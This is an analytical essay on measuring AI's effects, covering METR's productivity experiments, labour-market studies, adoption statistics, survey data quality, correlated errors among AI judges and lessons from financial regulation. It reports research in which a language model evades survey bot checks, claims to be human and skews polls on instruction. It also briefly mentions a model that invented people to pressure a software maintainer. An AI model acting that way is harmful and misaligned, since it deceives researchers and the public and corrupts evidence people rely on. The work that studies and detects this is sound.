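A record over time can show that something changed without showing that AI caused the change. To find out what AI caused, researchers usually need a comparison group of people or cases without AI, and such groups become hard to find as AI spreads. METR had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

In METR's first experiment, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). It began a second experiment that August to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that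 the new data were unreliable.

The second experiment was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first, and AI now cut their time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

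This kind of selection can even make an estimate fall while the true value rises. Suppose that AI saves 5% of the time on ordinary tasks and 50% on tasks that suit it, that all tasks are equally long, and that at first a fifth of them suit it. The average saving is 14%, and an experiment that includes every task will measure it correctly. Better models then raise the share of suitable tasks to two fifths, so the true saving rises to 23%. But developers have come to rely on AI for those tasks and withhold three quarters of them from the experiment. The experiment now measures a saving of 11%, so AI appears to have become less useful.

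The size of the bias in METR's data is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the ones that gained most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large effect and does not present the 20% as a best guess. This adjustment also cannot correct for tasks unlike any in the data, which may be the ones where AI helps most.

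METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off too. Some developers took on different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or produced work of a different quality with it. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it unclear how long either had taken. The developers' preference for working with AI was enough to weaken the comparison, without any model or company gaming the measure.

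### What can replace the missing comparison

METR lists six other approaches. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that fewer developers drop out or hold tasks back. It could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. But even more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more of them to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone a fixed task, observe how developers use AI in their normal work, send out questionnaires, or test AI agents on tasks without any people.

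METR has since tried several of these. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

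The comparison group in this design uses an older model, so nobody has to work without AI. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the results, much as statisticians link yearly price indexes into a long series. But the errors would accumulate. If each comparison had an independent error of about 20%, the product of five would typically be off by about 45%. Researchers also could not tell what people would have achieved without any AI, because the chain would start with its oldest model. And a fixed task that suits an experiment may not resemble the work people choose to do.

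Questionnaires cover more kinds of work but rely on people to guess what would have happened without AI. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, the average answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (as a forecast). METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate the effect. If so, the answers depend partly on what people have read about AI and productivity.

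METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic relied largely on the company's records, surveys and interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it had no comparable laboratory without AI against which to check that share.

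Tests of AI agents can be repeated without a human comparison group each time, but they have to keep up with the models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Such tests also measure what agents can do alone, which may differ from what they add to a person's work.

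### A dispute about young workers

Labour market researchers have a baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they still disagree about what AI has done. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks to whole firms, so a company having a bad year would not produce this pattern.

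Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply at the same time, in 2022, and that technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Hiring freezes often hurt junior staff first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because higher interest rates also affect young applicants in other industries.

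In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, compared how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole labour market with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. They found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but it had started to do so before ChatGPT.

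Both findings could be correct. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 1% of all employment, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by 0.13%, far too little to stand out in national figures.

More recent surveys have mostly supported the view that the overall effect is small. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, although reported use of AI had grown from about 5% of firms to about 18%, partly because the survey's wording changed. A company that quietly stops hiring graduates may not report this as an effect of AI on its total employment, so these answers are weaker evidence against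 a fall in employment among young workers.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a gain of 0.5%. Even if the executives are right, the loss will be hard to confirm from national totals. Under Weatherhead and colleagues' formula, with φ at 0.5, detecting a trend that small within three years would require monthly noise of no more than about 0.2%. The US labour force shrank by about 0.6% in the year to November 2026 alone.

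Detailed records like ADP's are more useful for this purpose because they can show a large change in a small group. But they can't show how many young people firms would have hired without AI. Researchers use older workers, or young workers in other occupations, as a comparison, and critics can always ask whether something other than AI affected the groups differently.

### Is AI spreading slowly enough?

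Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people confuse what AI can do with how quickly society adopts it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a new technology. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. They expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. If they are right, statisticians have time to build ordinary baselines, even if the models improve quickly.

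The figures for 2026 give them some support but depend heavily on what is counted. Jeffrey Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared three measures from late 2025 that put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. Brown (2026) discusses the comparison in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives the Census figure both as a plain share of firms and weighted by employment. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a figure based on payments.

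| What is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once (Census, late 2025) | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job (late 2025) | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI (September 2026) | 56% |
| Firms in the four-country survey of executives | 69% |
| US firms in an Atlanta Fed survey, weighted by number of employees (late 2025) | 78% |

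A bank with 40,000 staff and a landscaper with ten each count once in the first row. In the last row, all 40,000 bank employees count if any of them uses AI for something. None of the figures measures how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this point, noting that about 40% of American adults in one survey had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Similarly, more than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

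Adoption has also been fairly predictable. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the actual share in June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed, firms expected too much growth in 2023 but were close by the end of 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and about 21% did half a year later. Recent growth has been slightly faster than forecast. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the share had already reached 24.6% in early October. At the past year's pace of growth, half of US firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

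That pace leaves time to build a baseline for the typical firm. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption limits how fast AI can affect society, and the small effects that executives report fit their account. But adoption figures do not measure improvements in AI that a firm already uses. The firm counts as a user both before and after its supplier switches to a better model. METR's pilot suggests that a single switch can nearly double the speed of some work, and the firm does not need to make a new decision to adopt AI. A firm that has spent years reorganising its work around AI may therefore change quickly when the model improves.

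An average also hides the places where AI spreads fastest. In early 2025, METR could still recruit developers for tasks without AI, but within about a year so many refused to work without it that METR had to redesign its study. Over roughly the same period, most US firms did not use AI. Researchers will therefore lose their comparison group first in the occupations where AI matters most, and what they learn from slower adopters may not apply there. Researchers could face the same problem when studying influence over companies and governments, if AI comes to handle important decisions in a few large organisations while most small ones carry on as before.

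Many businesses that do not yet use AI could still provide a baseline. Researchers could record now who makes their decisions, how long each decision takes and whether the staff can explain it, then return after some of the businesses have adopted AI. Those that adopt it later would serve as a comparison group until then. The comparison would be imperfect, because the later adopters would differ from the early ones in size and industry, and some of their employees probably use AI without telling anyone. It would still be better than asking managers in 2030 to remember how they made decisions in 2026.

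## What happens when AI answers the surveys and analyses the data?

A record of how businesses make decisions is useful only if people supply the answers and researchers interpret them correctly. AI can interfere with both, because a language model can answer a survey meant for people, or sort, translate or score the answers that people gave. Either way, the survey may become less independent of what it measures. The damage is easier to repair when AI only processes the answers, because researchers can reread any that a model misclassified. If a model answered in someone's place, researchers cannot recover that person's opinion.

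### Can a language model pass as a survey respondent?

Researchers put attention checks in online surveys, such as an instruction to pick the third option, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a language model could get past them. The model took 20 checks 300 times each, posing as a different member of the US public every time. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

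Its answers also fitted the people it was imitating. When posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, it named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly, compared with 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school. But Westwood considers its overall score of 75% unrealistically high for the public.

A short instruction to favour a party changed the model's answers about candidates but not about which party it supported. Without the instruction, 38% of its responses backed the Republican in the 2028 presidential election, compared with 97% under a pro-Republican instruction and 1% under a pro-Democratic one. Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, depending on the poll, would have reversed the predicted result in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign.

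These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, 10 false responses can overturn a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 can overturn one of about 3 points. The margin of error on such a lead is about 5 points, so a careful reader would already have treated these polls as ties. But sampling errors tend to cancel out across polls, and false responses don't if they all favour one candidate. Westwood estimated that fewer than 30 false responses in each of five polls in a series of ten could make a narrow lead look like a tie. With 1,500 people in each poll, this would shift the average lead by about one point.

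In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this work conflates three phenomena: people using a language model to help write an answer, people giving an AI agent a survey link and letting it complete the whole survey, and agents operating without human involvement in a managed panel (a company's standing pool of respondents). Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but agents in a managed panel would also have to build a credible history and escape checks on identities, devices and unusual patterns across surveys. The reply adds that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot check the central claims.

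The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. The distinction is still a good one, and Westwood concedes part of it. He notes that an attacker would need panel accounts and would have to be selected for the survey. He thinks surveys that anyone can join are most at risk, and that those that contact people at random by telephone or post are probably immune. His experiment shows what an agent can do once it is in a survey, but it doesn't measure how many agents get in.

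### How many answers come from AI?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 AI-detection tests to 893 respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people they met in person. The in-person group showed how often real people fail each test. More than 16% of them failed some of the individual tests, so a researcher without this group would have mistaken many people for machines. The researchers kept the five tests that worked best. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed at least one of these, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate.

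Failing a test does not prove that an AI agent answered the survey, because people at home can look up answers or paste in text, which is harder to do with a research assistant in the room. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary by Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), treats the range of 6% to 41% as the share of bots on the platforms, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

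More sophisticated agents could have gone undetected, but Zhang and colleagues give reasons to think that few did. The tests caught every agent that used their extended version of Westwood's instructions without human help, and all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. Agents with human help sometimes escaped detection. One of these, ChatGPT Atlas, did so in a third of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. The tests never caught an agent designed with full knowledge of them, although its designer tried to beat only four of the five. Running that agent cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 that participants earned.

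At least for now, this cost deters people from running such an agent for the payment. If it halved every year, the agent would become profitable in less than three years. Someone who wants to swing a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost $324, so the main obstacle would be access to the panel. Tchernichovski and Jacoby also point out that people who run agents can learn which behaviour to suppress from every published set of tests.

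*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found fewer agents. It estimated that agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of the agents it detected resembled old-fashioned scripted bots. In a trial, Prolific's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not given them access to the detector.

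People more commonly get help from AI than hand over the whole survey. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded in the summer of 2025 whether participants copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, and asked them whether they had used AI. These signs suggested that 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk had used AI. The samples are small, and the researchers had no independent way to confirm AI use. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 may not all have been separate people. Xu and Malkin mention an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise text in a task.

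*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific, which suggest that about 9% got their answers from AI or another outside source. The table shows how much estimates like this depend on what researchers count.

| Sign that researchers looked for | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check for an AI agent | 1% or less | 11–16% |
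| Failing at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Copying and pasting, or admitting to AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Pasting text or typing too little for the length of the answer | 9% | – |

AI use can accompany better or worse answers, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that it always improves them. In the keystroke study, people flagged for suspected AI use did better than other participants, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's study, flagged participants did worse on a reading question, with 67% answering correctly compared with 91% of the others. They may have used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest. Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use on Prolific when they asked participants not to use it. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of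 participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Surveys about AI have an additional problem, because the people who let AI answer are not a random group. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests averaged 2.47, and those who passed averaged 1.04. The Mechanical Turk average was well above the in-person group's until the researchers removed the flagged responses.

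Removing AI-generated responses makes sense if no person gave those answers, but it can introduce a different bias into studies of dependence on AI by excluding some of the most dependent people because of that dependence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers rely heavily on AI in their jobs, and half of those 200 also let AI fill in the survey. If researchers delete these 100 responses, they will find heavy reliance among 11% of the remaining workers instead of 20% of the full group.

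Official statistics are less exposed to agents. *Public opinion trends in American society* explains that the risk is much greater when respondents can sign themselves up than when researchers choose them, and almost disappears in face-to-face interviews. The Census Bureau chooses which businesses to survey about AI, so agents cannot sign themselves up. An employee could still ask a language model to fill in the form, and the estimates in the table don't cover that case.

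### What do statistical offices use AI for?

The American Association for Public Opinion Research set up a task force on AI. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) report that researchers now widely use AI to transcribe, translate and clean survey data and to code open-ended answers. Coding means assigning each answer to a category on a standard list. For example, if a woman tells an interviewer that she does the books for a garage, someone must give her job an occupation code and her employer an industry code.

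In Zambia's labour force survey, interviewers assign these codes in the field. Rossow et al. (2025) found that a method based on language models did this substantially better than the interviewers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics planned to use an automated service to code occupations in the 2026 census, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*. The US Census Bureau is researching language models to replace its older coding software, as Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*. AIML4OS, a European project, describes its language-model prototypes as demonstrators that are not ready for production.

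The French statistical office, INSEE, already assigns industry codes with a classifier trained on 2.7 million examples. When the European list of industries changed, 52% of those examples had an old code that could correspond to more than one new code. INSEE's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes how the office used language models to relabel them. The classifier therefore learns from labels that other AI systems produced, and could learn their systematic mistakes too.

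A model that codes occupations more accurately can still damage a time series. Suppose a new model correctly moves one programmer in ten to a neighbouring occupation. Employment among programmers will appear to fall by 10% in a month, not much less than the 13% relative fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. An office that switches models deliberately can run both on the same answers and measure the jump. But if a supplier updates the model without notice, the office may not know it needs to do this, and the task force warns that users often can't see when such updates happen.

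Offices also have to impute missing answers, or fill them in based on what similar respondents said. A model trained on last year's answers will tend to reproduce last year's patterns. Suppose AI use among firms rises from 17% to 25% in a year, and 30% of firms don't respond. If the model imputes their answers at the old rate, the office will publish 22.6% and miss nearly a third of the growth. The same can happen when an office uses a model to estimate figures for towns or industries with few respondents. This risk of imputation is old, but it grows as change speeds up.

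None of these systems has a stake in the result. A coding model, for example, gains nothing if the number of programmers rises. The instrument is less independent of what it measures when the study is about AI itself, as in *Who's in Charge?*, where a Claude model rated conversations with Claude. The closest earlier case is probably regulators letting banks calculate their risks with their own models.

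### Why are ten AI judges worth fewer than two?

An obvious precaution is to have several models rate each item and take the average or the majority. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each of k judges has errors of the same size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = error variance of one judge × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

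Independent judges would reach the same variance with a smaller panel, whose size is

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent judges, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is about 1.7.

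| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority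 vote.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on about one in eleven of these. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. People's errors also overlap, but less. Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the task.

A panel of 32 models did no better on the same kinds of task. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. They also found that the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of human opinion about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would have. This second result is more worrying for studies of public opinion, because disagreement between people may be what the researcher wants to measure. Replacing at most two members of a small panel, often by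 swapping a strong model for a weaker one that made different mistakes, could make the panel both more diverse and slightly more accurate.

Larger collections of models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a figure of 87%. In that study, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

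Part of this agreement may be harmless. If a test's answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. This could also partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. But wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain agreement this high, and the correlation also affects grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

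The formula makes AI judges look better than they are, because correlation measures only how errors vary together from item to item and misses any error that is the same on every item. Averaging does not remove such an error, as in the example of clinics that all use the same agent, and comparing the judges with one another does not reveal it.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Researchers can detect it by having people label some of the items too. Prediction-powered inference, which Li, Yu and Li credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), combines a large set of AI labels with a small human reference sample. For an average, the estimator is

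corrected average = average AI label in the full set + average of (human label − AI label) in the human sample

The first term uses the large number of AI labels, and the second estimates and removes their bias. Even if the AI is inaccurate, the result will not be systematically too high or too low, but it will have a wide margin of error because the human and AI labels will differ a great deal.

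Suppose researchers want to know how often AI in effect makes a team's important decisions, so they ask 100,000 workers to describe the last one in their team. A language model classifies all the answers and puts the share made by AI at 30%. People then read a random 500 of the answers and count 120 decisions made by AI (24%), where the model counted 155 (31%). The correction is 24 − 31 = −7 points, so the estimate is 30 − 7 = 23%.

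When there are far more AI labels than human ones, the standard error is approximately

standard error = √(variance of (human label − AI label) ÷ size of the human sample)

Suppose the model and the readers disagreed on 65 of the 500 answers. The model classified 50 of these as made by AI, and the readers classified the other 15 that way. The standard error is then 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 if the researchers had used only the human labels.

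| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 30% | ±0.3 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |
| Both combined | 23% | ±3.1 points |

The AI labels alone look by far the most precise, but they are probably about 7 points off. Adding them to the human sample improves the estimate about as much as 230 more human labels would. Adding labels from a better model, one that disagreed with the readers on only 20 answers, would make the 500 human labels as informative as roughly 2,300.

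This saving is limited when models judge other models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This affects tests of the newest models most, because a more capable judge may not exist.

The method also needs labels that really come from people. Many researchers hire crowd workers to label data, and some workers use language models. Suppose a third of the 500 labels in the example come from an AI that always agrees with the researchers' model. The correction shrinks from −7 points to −4.7, and the estimate rises to 25.3%. The standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points, so the estimate looks more precise than it would with a clean sample. Researchers who see unusually close agreement between people and AI should therefore check how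 the people did the labelling.

The human-labelled sample must also resemble the rest of the data. A random sample does at first, but it can become outdated. If the supplier released an update that halved the model's bias, the old correction of −7 points would make new estimates 3.5 points too low. The correction could also become outdated if workers started to describe their decisions differently. Researchers can deal with both problems by drawing a new sample for every round of the survey, but with 500 labels per round, a change of less than about 4.5 points between two rounds could be due to chance.

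Human readers can correct a model's classification of an answer, but they cannot tell whether a person wrote the answer. They will correctly classify a decision even if an agent invented it. In principle, the same estimator could also help correct for answers written by agents. Researchers could interview a random part of an online sample in person and use the difference between each person's online and in-person answers as the correction. But people who have an agent answer a survey for a dollar will probably not turn up for an interview, so the people interviewed would no longer resemble the rest of the online sample.

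Stricter identity checks also change who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among those most likely to refuse biometric checks, and online surveys have been especially valuable for reaching such groups. A survey of how much influence people have over their governments would therefore miss some of the people who have the least influence.

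### Accidental error, shared bias and deliberate distortion

An accidental error is unrelated to the errors in other answers, such as a wrong occupation code for one worker. Both AI and people make accidental errors, and researchers observe them wherever they compare labels with a reference. These errors widen the margin of error, but a larger sample reduces their effect. AI that makes fewer of them than people, as in the Zambian survey, improves the data in this respect.

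Shared bias pushes many answers in the same direction, so neither a larger sample nor a larger panel of similar models removes it. Researchers observed it directly in the studies of AI judges, on questions for which they had an answer key or a human majority. Those studies don't show how much of the bias has entered published statistics. To find out, a statistical office would need to have people code a new sample and compare their codes with the AI's, for each industry and year, since the bias may change with each model.

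Field studies have found probable cheating by people who want to be paid for answers they did not write. These people usually don't care what the survey finds, but they can still shift the result, as the ratings of AI use on Mechanical Turk show. Westwood demonstrated that an agent can also follow an instruction to move a poll towards a chosen answer, but none of the field studies reports a deliberate campaign to do this. They were not designed to find one, and a careful attacker would keep each poll within its normal margin of error.

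An AI system might also distort survey data without anyone asking it to, though none of these studies observed that. The closest evidence is the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, but that happened in a cybersecurity exercise, not a survey.

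## Has financial regulation already faced these problems?

Anyone who thinks AI poses nothing new for measurement can point to finance, where bankers and traders have long had the motive, skill and money to distort the figures that governments rely on. For half a century, financial regulators have measured firms that respond to being measured, can move faster than official records, and often supply the data themselves. A large bank is an adaptive optimizer, with staff who look for a better arrangement whenever the rules change. Regulators continued to measure banks by abandoning indicators that had stopped working, keeping some methods secret, forcing firms to hand over data and fining those that lied. If this was enough for banks, measuring AI may only require doing more of it.

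How much comfort that offers depends on how well the repairs worked, how long they took and what made them possible.

### Britain's monetary targets

In 1976 the British government began to publish targets for the growth of the money supply, which it hoped would help to bring down inflation. The measure it settled on, sterling M3 (£M3), consisted mainly of the sterling deposits that people and companies in Britain held at banks. £M3 was a proxy for total spending, and the link between the two is

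growth in money + growth in velocity ≈ growth in national income, in cash terms

Velocity is national income divided by the money stock. If velocity is predictable, a government can steer spending by setting a target for the money stock. But if velocity unexpectedly falls by 4% a year, income grows by only about 6% when the money stock grows by 10%, and officials who take the 10% as a sign of coming inflation will raise interest rates too far.

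*Financial change and broad money*, a 1986 lecture by the Governor of the Bank of England, describes a break of this kind. Velocity had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a short interruption in the early 1970s, but after 1980 it fell by an average of 4% a year. Officials had already had one warning when models built on the statistics of the 1960s "proved useless" after the banking reforms of 1971, as Fforde (1982) recalled in *Setting monetary objectives*.

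Part of the break was a response to government controls. The government had penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, so companies borrowed by selling short-term IOUs that banks guaranteed but did not hold. This kept £M3 down without reducing credit. When the government abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could also move the business abroad. The government dropped the penalties in 1980, and lending that had bypassed the banks returned to their books. The target for £M3 growth in 1980–81 was 7% to 11%, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, but actual growth was 17.9% (Hansard, 1991).

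But much of the break had little to do with the target. Banks had begun to compete for mortgages, and household debt rose from about 40% of annual income to almost 70%. Companies and financial firms also held far more deposits than before. Goodhart's law therefore explains some of £M3's failure, and deregulation explains much of the rest.

The government also manipulated its own measure by selling more bonds than it needed to cover its deficit. Investors paid for the bonds out of bank deposits, so £M3 fell. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), Hotson, who was a junior economist at the Bank of England at the time, mentions allegations that company treasurers then profited by borrowing cheaply and depositing the money, which would have pushed £M3 back up.

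Officials could still set policy because they had evidence besides £M3. According to Hotson, the Governor in 1980, Gordon Richardson, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer, which is probably broken if it shows warm weather while there is frost on the trees. The economy was plainly shrinking, so the government cut interest rates from 17% to 16% in July 1980 and to 14% in November, although £M3 was far above its target. Inflation fell from 22% in May 1980 to 13% the following January. Strict targeting had lasted less than a year. The government kept publishing targets for £M3 but met only two of the six up to 1986, one of them after raising the range. It suspended the target in October 1985 and set none for broad money from March 1987.

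Britain's next guide for monetary policy was the exchange rate with the German mark, at first informally and from October 1990 through Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism. That ended in September 1992, when markets forced Britain out. A month later the government adopted an inflation target of 1% to 4%. In the Bank of England's 1996 lecture *Evolution of the monetary framework*, a later Governor concluded that it was better to target inflation directly and use all the available evidence to forecast it, because any intermediate target can prove unreliable and policymakers lose credibility when they override it.

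This repair is the part of the episode that is hardest to apply to AI. Statisticians already measured inflation itself, so officials could see that the proxy had failed and could stop using it. Researchers who come to distrust override rates as a measure of human influence can turn to other proxies, but they have no direct measure of influence.

### Keeping the models secret

Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has run stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. It writes a scenario and runs each bank's data through its own models. The result has real consequences, because since 2020 it has helped to determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement includes

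stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

All of these are percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its ratio falls from 13% to 10.2% in the scenario, and it plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is then 3.4%, or $34 billion. If it swapped some loans for equally risky ones whose losses the Fed's models underestimate, its lowest ratio might be 10.6%, and it would need $4 billion less capital without being any safer.

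For years the Fed published the scenarios and results but described its models only in outline, partly to prevent this. It also worried that banks would copy its models and stop developing their own, so the whole industry would miss the same risks. A panel of AI judges has a similar weakness if they all make the same mistakes.

An earlier regulator, the agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, published its entire stress-test model as a rule in 2001. The two companies guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt, and the government had to take control of both in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the model badly underestimated mortgage losses because the agency never updated its parameters and because its house-price scenario was too mild. Neither fault depended on the companies gaming the model. A model can also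 become outdated because it is hard to change once it is a published rule.

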